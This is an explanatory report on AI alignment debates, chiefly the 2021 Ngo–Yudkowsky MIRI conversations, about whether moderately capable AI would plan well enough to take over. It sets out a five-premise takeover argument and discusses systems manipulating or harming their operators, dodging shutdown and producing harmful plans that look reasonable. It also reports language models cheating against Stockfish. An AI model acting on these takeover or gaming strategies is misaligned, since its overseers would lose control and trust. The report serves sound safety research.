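# Whether a moderately capable AI would plan towards goals well enough to take over

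## The question and its parts

Most people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, accept that a machine vastly more intelligent than all of humanity could be dangerous. They disagree about machines only slightly beyond human ability. The best-known form of that disagreement goes back to 5 September 2021, when Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how far above human level a system could get before it would decide to take over, if developers trained it only to do things like answer questions and understand the world.

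Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worried about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. Ngo had written a report on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across roughly the range of subjects that people can. The series page for *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists him as "now at OpenAI", but he has since resigned and works independently, according to the podcast Manifold. Filan (2022) interviewed him about the report and the debate in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Yudkowsky and Ngo typed their exchange in a chat channel while Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated and a few colleagues read along. MIRI published the logs almost unedited, followed by conversations with Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and other researchers, many about how fast AI would progress.

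Yudkowsky would normally call the gap between a "village idiot" and "Einstein" very narrow on the scale of possible minds, but in his reply to Ngo he thought it made a structural difference. In the transcript of their discussion, he allowed that a system that reached the village-idiot level by training on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, provided Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. The Einstein level concerned him more, and at Ngo's suggestion they discussed it. The dispute is therefore about the first systems to reach a fairly thin band of ability, around the best human scientists and somewhat above them.

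### Why the answer mattered

Ngo had opened the conversation by agreeing that it seems very difficult for humans to align arbitrarily capable AI, but he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he expected AI to be doing most of the work by then. In the summary that the two exchanged three days later, he said that AI systems will probably become strongly superhuman at understanding the world and at narrower work such as alignment research before they become strongly superhuman at seeking power. If so, there is a period in which people can hand alignment to AI systems that are capable enough to help and not yet inclined to take control. Joe Carlsmith later took up this hope in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, which treats such automation as an especially important use of AI labour and examines the different ways it could fail.

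Yudkowsky thought such a period was of little use unless somebody could do something decisive in it. He expected that, in the best case, AGI would stay limited to a few groups for between three months and two years. After that, too many groups would have it, and one of them would scale it up to the point of catastrophe. Somebody therefore had to carry out what he calls a pivotal act, which means using AI to do something large enough to stop others from building a catastrophic one. His usual example is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He uses it to convey how much power an adequate act would need and how far outside ordinary politics it would fall, not as a proposal.

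The formal definition of "pivotal act" is stricter than its conversational use. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes that definition, "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and complains that most people picked the term up from context after MIRI released the 2021 conversations. Almost any useful piece of work might help the world a little, and Yudkowsky wanted a term for the few things that would decide the outcome.

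Ngo's first candidate was to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would require a system to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he thought more dangerous than designing nanomachines. Ngo called this a crux, meaning that his own view depended on it. He also suggested monitoring all AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could run a joint one without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Another suggestion was to produce arguments or demonstrations compelling enough to make world leaders slow down. Ngo and Yudkowsky did not settle either of these later suggestions. Yudkowsky thought the monitoring would be politically unrealistic, or too weak at any realistic level. He classed the compelling arguments as superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align.

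These replies reflected Yudkowsky's general doubt that a weak system could do enough to matter. He could think of nothing decisive to do with a system just barely smarter than a human, except build a friendly AI, and making a system trustworthy enough for that job would require already having the solution it was meant to find. He remarked that if a rock could save the world, he could build "a very safe rock". He said he would change his mind if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem were enough to save the world. He would then start researching that approach at once, because a powerful theorem-prover might well be possible without the dangerous kind of planning.

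Ngo objected that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default", though he was willing to work within it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* raises a related objection, that humanity could change course through many acts by many people and institutions, which would require more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. If only one overwhelming act will do, the systems that are safe to use are too weak to help. But if many modest contributions can bring safety, a system too weak for any pivotal act may still be worth having, and the order in which abilities arrive matters greatly.

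### Terms

Most of the systems at issue start from a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that whenever the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights, to improve its performance. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, but developers have not yet adapted it to a particular job.

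That happens in post-training, and the method that matters most here is reinforcement learning. The training process rewards the model's desirable outputs and penalises the rest, which makes the model more likely to produce whatever was rewarded. Human raters can judge the outputs, or in subjects like mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can do so. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use. Reasoning models, for instance, write out intermediate steps before they answer.

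An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act over many steps. The tools may include a web browser or control of a computer. A user typically states the goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans, acts, looks at the result and tries again with little supervision.

The question has changed somewhat since 2021, when the obvious example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was almost purely a product of pre-training. Ngo took GPT-3 as evidence that a system could do a fair amount of reasoning without being very "agentic". He added that he would be significantly less optimistic if models could not learn to reason until they had learned to perform tasks in complex reinforcement-learning environments. That is not quite what happened, since GPT-3 could do some reasoning without such training. But today's strongest models owe much of their reasoning ability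 to reinforcement learning, and companies run them as agents. They therefore fit Ngo's condition, a system that learns only to answer questions and understand the world, less well than GPT-3 did.

In this report, a *moderately capable* AI is one that matches or somewhat exceeds the best human experts on many intellectual tasks but is not vastly beyond all of humanity. "Human level" describes this only loosely, because abilities do not rise together. Bengio and colleagues call the profile of current systems "jagged". In July 2025, models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while agents could be thrown off by a pop-up advertisement on a website. A moderately capable system may therefore be worse than an ordinary office worker at something that a takeover would require.

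*Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over decisions and humans can no longer take it back. This is broader than destroying the world, the outcome often discussed in the transcripts. A system that nobody could overrule or switch off would have taken over even if it left everyone alive and comfortable. Stealing money or causing a deadly accident would not count as takeover if the system's operators then shut it down. The definition also excludes people seizing power with the help of an obedient AI, which is a serious danger but does not depend on the AI's own goals.

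The remaining term causes the most confusion. Yudkowsky uses the word "consequentialism" for a way of choosing actions, and Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines it as selecting policies on the basis of their predicted consequences. A chess program that searches many moves ahead does this on a small scale: it predicts where each move would lead, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best prospects. A person who goes to the airport in order to be in Oxford that evening does it across several areas of life at once. The name used here is *consequentialist planning*, because it has nothing to do with consequentialism in ethics, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are. Someone can hold such a theory and decide nearly everything by habit or rule. The chess program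 plans and has no moral views at all. (Soares and Yudkowsky also use wider notions, behaviourist wanting and the outcome pump, that look only at what a system brings about.)

### The argument in five premises

Writers often present the case for an early takeover as one continuous story. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a later restatement on MIRI's website, starts from AI that could greatly speed up large-scale new science, on the order of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. Its summary moves from there to the claim that such systems will likely pursue unwanted goals, and then to catastrophe as the default outcome, even with significant countermeasures. The steps are easier to examine separately:

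1. **Hard, long tasks require consequentialist planning.** A long task here is one with many dependent steps and repeated correction, over hours, weeks or longer. The premise is that no system could do such work reliably by recalling familiar patterns.
2. **Systems acquire this planning near human level, before the useful work is done.** The useful work is whatever would make later and stronger systems safe, whether that is a pivotal act or a large body of alignment research.
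3. **The planning serves lasting goals of the system's own.** These are goals that persist from one task to the next and do not simply repeat what the current user asked for.
4. **Trained restraints fail to hold it back.** The restraints include rules, habits of obedience and a willingness to accept correction and shutdown.
5. **The ability suffices for takeover, directly or through self-improvement.** The system either wins with the abilities it has, or first uses them to build something stronger.

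All five premises are claims about what happens by default. Yudkowsky insisted on this throughout the 2021 exchange. When Ngo summarized him as predicting that alignment techniques "will" fall short, he objected to the unconditional "will" and accepted Ngo's proposed qualification, "on our current trajectory". He also told Ngo that very little is "universally necessary" across the space of possible designs. So premise 1 could hold even if somebody could in principle design an AI that is a brilliant scientist but never plans, because it concerns the systems that developers are likely to build first, with methods resembling present ones. This makes the premises harder to refute with ingenious hypothetical designs, but ordinary evidence about how such systems turn out can still count against them.

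The premises are independent enough that a reader can accept or reject them one by one, and rejecting each leads to a different prediction. In 2021, Ngo roughly granted premise 1 for the sake of argument and denied premise 2. Even if some level of intelligence brings real-world goals with it, he saw "a lot of space" between that level and ours. Someone else might agree that planning arrives early but deny premise 3, expecting planners that work on whatever task a user sets and stop when it is finished. Someone who denies only premise 4 expects a system that has its own aims but lets people switch it off. A reader who grants everything up to premise 5 may still expect the first hostile planners to lose because humans notice them in time.

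The full argument needs all five premises, so its probability is that of premise 1, times that of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on. At 80% for each step the product is about 33%, and at 95% it is about 77%. The probabilities must be conditional because one fact can affect the probability of several premises. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, for example, might cause planning to emerge sooner and also give it lasting goals, and multiplying five separately estimated probabilities would then give too low a result. The product covers only moderately capable systems, so it is not the overall probability of takeover. Someone who rejects premise 2 or premise 5 for these systems may well accept it for the much stronger ones that follow. In that case the danger only comes later, and the question becomes what people manage to do in the meantime.

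## What counts as goal-directed planning

All five premises concern a kind of planning, and their plausibility depends on what counts as planning. The word could apply to anything that reliably produces a result, including a thermostat, or only to systems that picture several futures and choose among them, which may exclude a cat stalking a mouse. Yudkowsky and Soares often argue from a broad notion and Ngo from a narrower one, which explains part of their disagreement.

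### Results, mechanism and action

The broadest notion is the *outcome pump*, which Yudkowsky originally described in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) as an imaginary device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. It can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. For example, if it resets 99% of the histories in which a fair coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, the odds of tails go from 1:1 to 99:1.

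In the essay's main example, a wheelchair user tries to get his mother out of a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so he specifies the outcome as the greatest possible distance between her and the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her into the air. The device also has a regret button, and it resets nearly every history in which the user presses the button. In the history that remains, a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it. Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how hard it is to specify what people value, and he has since complained that readers take it for a claim about what AI can understand. The story also shows how a device with no mind can defeat an attempt to stop it.

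An outcome pump, with or without a time machine, is anything that makes an outcome happen from many starting points and more often than it otherwise would. Because the actual world runs only once, somebody has to choose which starting points count and what "otherwise" means. The definition is broad enough to make fire an outcome pump for ash, since fire reliably turns wooden houses into ash.

A *consequentialist planner* must work the way a chess program that searches ahead does: it predicts where each available action leads, scores the results and picks the best action. If A is the set of actions it considers, f(a) the result it predicts for action a, and u the scoring function, then it chooses

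a* = the action a in A for which u(f(a)) is highest.

When a planner is unsure what an action will lead to, it weights each possible outcome's score by its probability and picks the action with the highest average. Arbital notes that this requires numerical scores, not just a ranking of outcomes. A ranking doesn't determine whether an even chance of the best and worst outcomes is better than the certainty of one in between. Instead of evaluating actions one at a time, a planner can also start from the desired outcome and work backward through what would bring it about until it reaches something it can do now.

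The formula is close to the one that Yudkowsky offered in his 2021 conversations with Ngo: a search for inputs that make a "result function" produce outputs that a second function scores highly. He chose the abstract wording because his usual terms had confused people. The formula describes a problem that things other than planners could also solve. A time machine could find the high-scoring input, and so could natural selection, given long enough. Yudkowsky intends this generality. He said that the idea only made sense to him when he added a third example, a time-travel story he was writing, to the two he already had, human intelligence and evolution. He thinks the danger comes from "the search being strong and effective at all", whatever carries it out.

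An *agent* is a planner whose chosen actions affect the world it is in. It acts, observes what happened and plans again. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical obstacles to describing agents, explains that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as separate from its environment, as a chess player is separate from the board. A real agent is part of its environment, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as another physical system whose parts can change.

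Soares's notion of wanting is closest to the outcome pump. He set it out in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), in reply to people who thought language models had turned out not to want much. He says an AI wants a result "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps bringing that result about from many starting points, whatever obstacles it meets. His example, which he credits to Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, even if they didn't know how it worked inside.

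Wanting in this behaviourist sense comes in degrees, and Soares makes no claim about feelings. Many people still dislike the vocabulary. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The definition still holds, because we can observe whether a system keeps reaching the same outcome despite obstacles. But the objection is a good one when a writer infers more than the observation supports, such as that a system which persists at one task would persist at others.

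### Thermostats, chess engines and cats

A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees from many starting temperatures, and restores that temperature after somebody opens a window. This makes it an outcome pump, though a weak one, since it cannot do anything about a broken boiler. It is not a planner, because it compares a reading with a setting and switches the heating on or off without predicting anything. Its engineers did any planning involved. The computer scientist Robert Kowalski counts it as an agent in *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More*, alongside a fox, a louse and a passenger on the London Underground, because all of them have to respond to a changing world. That use of the word is reasonable but too broad for an argument about takeover.

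Ngo later warned against drawing the line too sharply. In *ricraz's shortform*, a collection of his notes, he discusses shard theory, which describes a learned mind as a collection of smaller drives called "shards". Its proponents had estimated that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. The theory appeals to Ngo because it allows a gradual spectrum from "heuristic" to "agent", in which simple habits can combine into something that plans towards goals.

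A chess engine that searches ahead is a planner. It also wants checkmate in Soares's sense, because it can reliably steer the board into checkmate however the opponent moves. Both its planning and its wanting are limited to chess, though. The engine predicts only chess positions, so it can work around an opponent's clever defence but not around a person reaching for the power cable. Arbital contrasts this with people, who can make a chess move in order to win a game, and so win a tournament and its prize money, and then use the money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. This ability to follow consequences from one subject into another is what would make a planner dangerous, and neither the formula nor the behaviourist definition guarantees it.

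Chess also shows how an observer can recognise strong goal-directedness from outside. Someone facing a far better player can be more confident that the player will win than that they will make any particular move. A weak engine may have habits, such as grabbing the centre even when that is a mistake. But according to Arbital, once an engine plays far beyond human level, no description of such habits takes precedence over "it makes the moves that will win". A reader of the entry objected that two superhuman engines might still have recognisable styles, one attacking and one defensive. That seems right whenever several moves win equally well, but such a style wouldn't make an engine lose, so an observer could predict its win just as confidently.

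The cat is a harder case. Ngo observed that an animal's visual cortex does impressive work that looks like pattern recognition rather than a search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but pointed out that the visual cortex is only part of the animal. The whole cat somehow finds movements that end with a caught mouse, and it finds different ones for a different room and mouse. Ngo proposed that most of the consequentialism must then lie between the part of the brain that sees the mouse and the part that moves the limbs.

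Yudkowsky thought it was risky to look for goal-directed planning in only one place. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain. The next time, the cat may just use the adjusted patterns, with no obvious search. Those patterns all help the cat catch the mouse because past failures and successes shaped them, just as evolution shaped the brain that learns from those attempts. Someone who examined each neuron for signs of planning would find none and could wrongly conclude that the cat's behaviour isn't directed at a goal.

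Kowalski's *The Meaning of Life* describes an imaginary designer who starts from a louse's goals and reasons backwards until only rules of the form "if this, do that" remain, such as "if the louse is hungry and there is food ahead, it eats." The designer needs the goals to derive the rules, but the louse only has to follow the rules. On the definitions above, the louse is an outcome pump that a planner built. A cat is mostly an outcome pump that evolution and learning built, though it may also do a little planning.

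Arbital calls systems like this "pseudoconsequentialist". Its other examples include a rat repeating the turns that once led to food, and a program that plays the video game Pong by repeating whatever won before. Such systems rely on past search. They resemble planners and can be very effective while conditions stay much the same, but they can fail when conditions change. Natural selection did not respond at once when humans invented birth control, whereas a planner with reproduction as its goal and an accurate model of the world would have avoided contraceptives from the start. Yudkowsky said that humans do more explicit searching than cats, and that this is part of why "humans have spaceships and cats do not".

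### Plans that somebody else carries out

Suppose a system has no tools and only prints plans, which people read before deciding what to do. By the definitions above, it is a planner but not an agent, and Ngo thought this distinction could matter a great deal. He asked why such a system should not be as free of goals as the visual cortex, which identifies objects without trying to achieve anything by doing so.

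In the transcript, Yudkowsky responded by asking how the system selects the plans that people see. If training rewards plans that people approve, the system is searching for outputs that lead to approval, which is an outcome in the world like any other. If training somehow selects for plans that work, the plans themselves steer events to a high-scoring result once people follow them. He compared a planner without consequentialism to "nonwet water". He also did not see why having people carry out the plans should help much. If a superintelligence designs a molecular machine, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory directly or a person retypes it into an email.

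Soares's version of the idea does not depend on what kind of machine does the planning. He asked Ngo to imagine a written plan for founding a start-up that makes its founder rich virtually every time anyone tries it. To be that reliable, the plan has to include ways of noticing trouble and correcting for it, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding competitors' psychological weak points. Such a plan would be alarming whoever or whatever wrote it. Soares summarised Yudkowsky's view as "the consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He added that an AI that replans as events unfold counts as a plan in this sense, and so does a loop in which people and an AI replan together.

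The start-up example shows that a printed plan can be dangerous, but not that the system that printed it would do anything dangerous by itself. The people who carry out the plan can read it first and refuse, at least where they understand it. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) warns against relying on this kind of separation between planning and acting. Its protagonist has built a text predictor with carefully placed deficiencies and believes that they prevent unbounded harm. The essay treats optimisation as the source of the danger and agents as the means by which it does damage. One critic of the essay complained that people hold this view of consequentialism with great confidence without ever examining what the metaphors mean. He thought it plainly false, on any reasonable definitions, that agency and the power to optimise are independent. The criticism is fair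 insofar as a slogan cannot establish how easily a text predictor becomes an agent, which depends on how the system works and what people connect it to.

### The hypothetical planner

Ngo then offered a clearer example, a system that receives a goal and a description of a situation it is not in, and outputs a plan for reaching the goal from that situation. He said this system produces consequentialist plans but differs from one that is "directly trying to achieve goals in the situation it's actually in". In his written summary two days later, he defined a consequentialist as a system that has problem-solving skills *and* uses them to choose actions that achieve its goals, whereas the hypothetical planner has only the skills.

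Yudkowsky accepted that the system was coherent and said that, if someone could build it, it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that ordinary training would produce it, because optimising a system for planning in hypothetical situations need not yield one that cares only about hypothetical situations. Natural selection, for example, favoured reproduction but did not produce creatures that explicitly aim to reproduce as much as possible. He also worried that a plan that would kill or corrupt its operators in the imagined situation might do the same to the people who read it in the real one.

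Yudkowsky's other reply has become the best known. He argued that if the safe-seeming planner is given the actual world as its hypothetical, with nothing inside it changed, it becomes the dangerous system that people had been picturing, without acquiring any inner "caring". Soares said that some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but said that the hypothetical planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening version, meaning that a trivial program around the planner could feed it the current situation and carry out whatever it recommended.

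Ngo agreed that the two systems can be very similar, but said they can sometimes be quite different. Developers might, for instance, train a system to output only short, high-level plans, which leave little room for manipulating the reader. Yudkowsky replied that he could safely build something that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" because no work went into finding that plan. To find a short plan that really could save the world, a system would have to understand a great many complicated things, and he thought the danger lay in that understanding.

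Ngo also asked whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on how to manipulate the people carrying out the solution. Yudkowsky thought 1% was far too much. He said that a system that designs nanomachines and spends even 1% of its thinking on killing its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never completes the thought.

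Developers have since turned Yudkowsky's one line of outer command into an ordinary product, the AI agent, so it would be unwise to count on planners staying confined to hypothetical problems. But the hypothetical planner takes both a situation and a goal as inputs, and the command changes only the situation. Somebody still has to supply the goal, and if that person asks for something harmless and specifies it well, the resulting agent works towards it. The exchange therefore shows that a planner can very easily become an agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have goals that nobody gave it.

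A planner is part of the actual situation it plans in, along with its operators and its off switch, whereas an imaginary situation need not include it. *Embedded Agency* treats reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner as an unsolved theoretical problem. In practice, though, a crude self-description may be enough, and a planner that receives one can find plans that involve its own continued operation, which it would not have found by planning for a hypothetical factory or battlefield.

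### A language model with a goal in its prompt

A user can already ask a language model how to achieve almost anything, describe each obstacle as it arises, and get suggestions that take the obstacle into account. If the model is connected to tools, the combined system keeps working towards the user's goal. In Soares's sense, the system wants that goal, but it would want something else if the user typed a different request.

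In the comments under Soares's post, a critic argued that this made the definition useless for the purpose. Nobody disputes that a model can suggest sensible ways to get almost anything a user asks about, but such a model has no lasting wants of its own. It can therefore help with a long task without posing the danger Soares had in mind. Another comment proposed a sharper test, which is whether a system that can explain how to solve a problem also solves the problems that interrupt its explanation. A system that only explains does nothing if the user closes the window halfway through its answer.

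A defender of the post replied that wanting what the prompt says is still wanting, and that the post's title is about wanting, not "hidden uncontrollable wanting". He thought people should first agree that systems that can do long tasks will want things, and then argue about whether those wants will be visible and controllable. He readily granted that a system that reliably wanted what its prompt told it to want would be very safe.

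Part of the dispute is about what to count as the agent. The model alone may only answer questions and have no persistent target, but the model combined with the written goal and the loop that keeps consulting the model plainly has one. Critics were reassured that people had written the loop and the goal, and that they could read the model's intermediate steps in plain language. They also said this reassurance would end once most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning instead of from human engineering and the imitation of human text. Much of the strongest models' reasoning ability now comes from reinforcement learning, so nobody can assume that the prompt is the only source of an agent's aims.

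The prompt also lets the model choose how to reach the goal. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers had language models play against Stockfish, a powerful chess program. Some of the models cheated, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which used Stockfish itself to help it win. Because people had set the goal of winning, the experiment is weak evidence that the models had goals of their own. It is rather better evidence that people can set a model's goal without controlling how the model reaches it.

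How persistently a system pursues an outcome and where that outcome comes from are separate questions. Persistence matters because a sufficiently persistent system might work around obstacles, including its operators. A system with a strange goal that gives up at the first difficulty is mostly a nuisance. The source of the goal matters because an agent that takes its goal from a prompt will change course when the prompt changes, whereas one that acquired its goal in training may treat the new prompt as an obstacle. Even a goal the user chose can be unsafe if the system is persistent enough, as when the beam fell before the man with the outcome pump could press the button.

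## Whether hard, long tasks require goal-directed planning

Premise 1 is that nothing could do hard, long tasks reliably by recalling familiar patterns, so whatever does them must choose its actions by their consequences. Nobody has proved this, and the people who believe it most firmly tend to argue for it poorly because they find it obvious. Soares calls his version almost tautological. Yudkowsky told Ngo that people would need "homework exercises" to see it and that he didn't know which ones to give them. Their arguments are still clear enough to test, as are those of the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes.

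### Red cars and blue cars

Early in his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued by analogy that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. Developers could perhaps train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they couldn't leave out the ability, because colour doesn't affect steering or braking. Whatever the training process finds for red cars will very nearly work for blue ones.

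Yudkowsky thinks science and conquest are related in much the same way. A hard problem breaks up into many subproblems. Solving them all with overlapping patterns is easier than learning a separate trick for each, and he expects most kinds of search to find those patterns first. Patterns general enough to work across so many subproblems will also work on problems outside the training. A plausible example is working out what a goal requires, noticing what is missing and looking for a way to supply it, which helps in a coup as much as in scientific research.

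Yudkowsky's main evidence is that people can design cars, even though their brains evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans and have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". He also pointed to GPT-3, which generalised more widely, and with a simpler design, than even he had argued for in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific subjects.

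He was more specific about science, arguing that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually has to design experiments to test them. Designing an experiment means searching for a set-up whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true, which is already consequentialist planning. This is the best part of the argument because it doesn't depend on any hidden resemblance between tasks.

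Yudkowsky had told Ngo that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo accepted that but objected that ignorance also creates the opposite bias, because we tend to lump human abilities together as one thing until we know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed at once and said that somebody who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much quicker to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

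Both biases are surely real, but nobody knows how large either one is, so we can't use them to judge whether science and takeover are as similar as red and blue cars or as different as cars and helicopters. The analogy works because everyone already knows that paint is superficial. Yudkowsky believes he can see that the difference between science and takeover is superficial too, but by his own account he has had little luck explaining what they share.

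Yudkowsky made an exception for a theorem-prover, which he thought possible without dangerous planning. It might work by memorising huge numbers of fairly shallow proof patterns. It would need an outer program to direct the search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, but that program would plan only in the way that a chess engine does. So even on Yudkowsky's view, a task can be very hard without requiring a system that makes plans about the world as a whole.

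Ngo proposed an agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days as another possible exception. It would reason powerfully about its data, but if it ran for a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because its training never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would stay where developers set them. As he remembered it, a language model called Transformer-XL had learned to handle stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then coped with about 4,000.

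Even if the limit held, the forgetful scientist would not refute premise 1, because it fails at month-long tasks, as the premise predicts for a system that can't keep to a goal. It might instead count against premise 2, by showing that people can get a lot of valuable science out of short tasks.

### Returning to the target

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that a system that succeeds at long tasks must keep returning to the same target, whatever gets in the way. The world is large, mostly out of view and full of surprises, so anything that attempts a long task will meet many obstacles. If it switches to a new target at each obstacle, it won't reliably reach the one it started with.

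The standard is demanding. Suppose a project involves a hundred setbacks, and failing to recover from any one of them ruins it. A system that recovers 95% of the time will finish about six such projects in a thousand. To finish nine in ten, it has to recover 99.9% of the time.

Soares regards success at long tasks and wanting things as two aspects of the same thing, because by "wanting" he means only this kind of persistence. He gives the example of humans, who still wanted good meals after they had hunted a prey animal to extinction, and found something else to eat.

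In an earlier discussion, Soares explained why we can't avoid all this by having an AI write a complete plan for a complicated task and then switching it off. If a biologist plans ten experiments with three possible results each, a plan that covers every sequence of results has 59,049 branches. The right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the subject, and the complete plan would have to include that rethinking even for results that never occur. It takes far less work to keep a reasoner running and have it think only about the results that do occur.

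An oracle (an AI that only answers questions) can therefore give only a few kinds of answer when asked to plan a long project. It may find no plan, or run out of time or memory. It may recommend running another reasoner as events unfold, and then that reasoner is the one people need to worry about. Or it may ask for new observations and return one step at a time, and so do that reasoner's job itself. This is a better argument than the one from the definition of wanting, because it explains why something has to keep thinking during the project.

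Byrnes later reviewed Soares's post and put its main insight more clearly. Investors complain that language models can't found and run companies as well as Jeff Bezos, while people who worry about AI are relieved that the same models don't seem to pursue long-range goals on their own. Byrnes points out that both groups are describing the same fact, so solving the investors' problem would also remove the reason for relief. He still voted strongly against including the post in a review of the best writing of 2023, partly because it didn't mention any of the real grounds for hope, such as the possibility that people will decline to build fully autonomous systems and stay in the loop themselves.

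Paul Christiano, who took part in the later 2021 conversations, thought Soares had overstated the connection. He argued that a system can be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X in any sense that matters for risk. He suggested testing this by asking the system the same question about Y. If it answers just as well and shows no sign of still pursuing X, it is good at predicting the consequences of actions and has no attachment to X.

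Christiano does expect more powerful systems to want things, but because he thinks a system that earns high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. He expects this tendency to grow with general competence and sees no special connection with long tasks. If he is right, every new language model already provides some evidence about whether capable systems want things, and people who expected agents should be changing their minds a little with each one.

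He asked Soares to name a task that AI could not do without wanting things. He suspected that the answer would be something like "go to the moon", and that Soares would still be writing such posts once AI had made research and development ten times faster. He also found one of Soares's examples, writing a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing, unconvincing. A writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then plant the hints, and it isn't clear which of those steps would be hard.

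Another commenter described how an AI system might complete a six-month project without having the project's outcome as its goal. People review each hour of the system's work and rate how promising it looks for the long-term objective. The system then learns to do work that reviewers rate highly, rather than to bring about the objective by any available means. Many companies operate somewhat like this, with a manager who thinks about next year and employees who think about this week's assignment. The commenter left open how much this arrangement would reduce performance.

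In this arrangement, the reviewers bring the work back to the target after each setback. Soares's argument holds for the people and the machine together. It doesn't follow that the machine would keep working towards the target if the people stopped, which is what matters for the risk of takeover.

One reader wanted falsifiable predictions from Soares and offered some of his own. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Somebody replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about what "tool-like" meant, and that defining it precisely would take substantial scientific progress. The first reader said he only wanted a bet that people could judge, perhaps by polling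 researchers on how much a system seemed to want things.

The request was reasonable, because Soares had written that success at long tasks without wanting would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, and a claim that strong should rule out something we could observe. The deadline has passed, but the more interesting half of the prediction can't be judged true or false because "tool-like" has no agreed meaning.

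Newer coding agents haven't settled the question. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* sought Byrnes out after noticing how capable Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become, even though it still behaved in a friendly and corrigible way. Soares could say that such an agent keeps returning to its task when a test fails, and Christiano could reply that the task is the user's and the agent will switch to another when asked.

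### The space of plans

Wentworth's argument is about plans and does not depend on who or what makes them. Raymond Arnold retold it as a lightly fictionalised dialogue in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* The argument starts with an imagined list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve gathering resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Most also involve something that plans by considering consequences, because that is a fairly simple and effective way to get things done. And most ways of gathering resources are hostile to human values, because those values are complicated and a plan has to meet many conditions to respect them.

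The last step rests on a calculation. Each condition that rules out half of the remaining plans takes one bit of information to specify, so k such conditions leave 1/2^k of the plans, and twenty leave about one in a million. Wentworth claims that specifying consequentialist planning takes few bits, while specifying what people care about takes a great many.

Arnold's first thought was that a careful researcher could ask an oracle for plans and discard the unfriendly ones. But the researcher might not recognise the unfriendly plans, and would have to read a great many plans to find a good one. Wentworth thinks people imagine that if they asked for a hundred plans, about half would be pretty reasonable. Training the oracle to give only reasonable-looking plans might not help, since it could learn to give harmful plans that look reasonable.

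The calculation assumes that plans are drawn at random from all possible plans, but no developer generates plans that way. A language model that has read the medical literature will suggest drug targets and clinical trials, because those are what people suggest, and most such plans are harmless even when they fail. Wentworth's argument applies better to a system that searches far beyond anything people have tried and keeps whatever scores well.

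Ngo responded in the comments by keeping the argument and changing the task. In place of curing cancer, which he labelled version E, he put the following:

- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a Shakespeare-level poem
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- G: take over the USA
- H: solve the alignment problem
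- I: take over the galaxy

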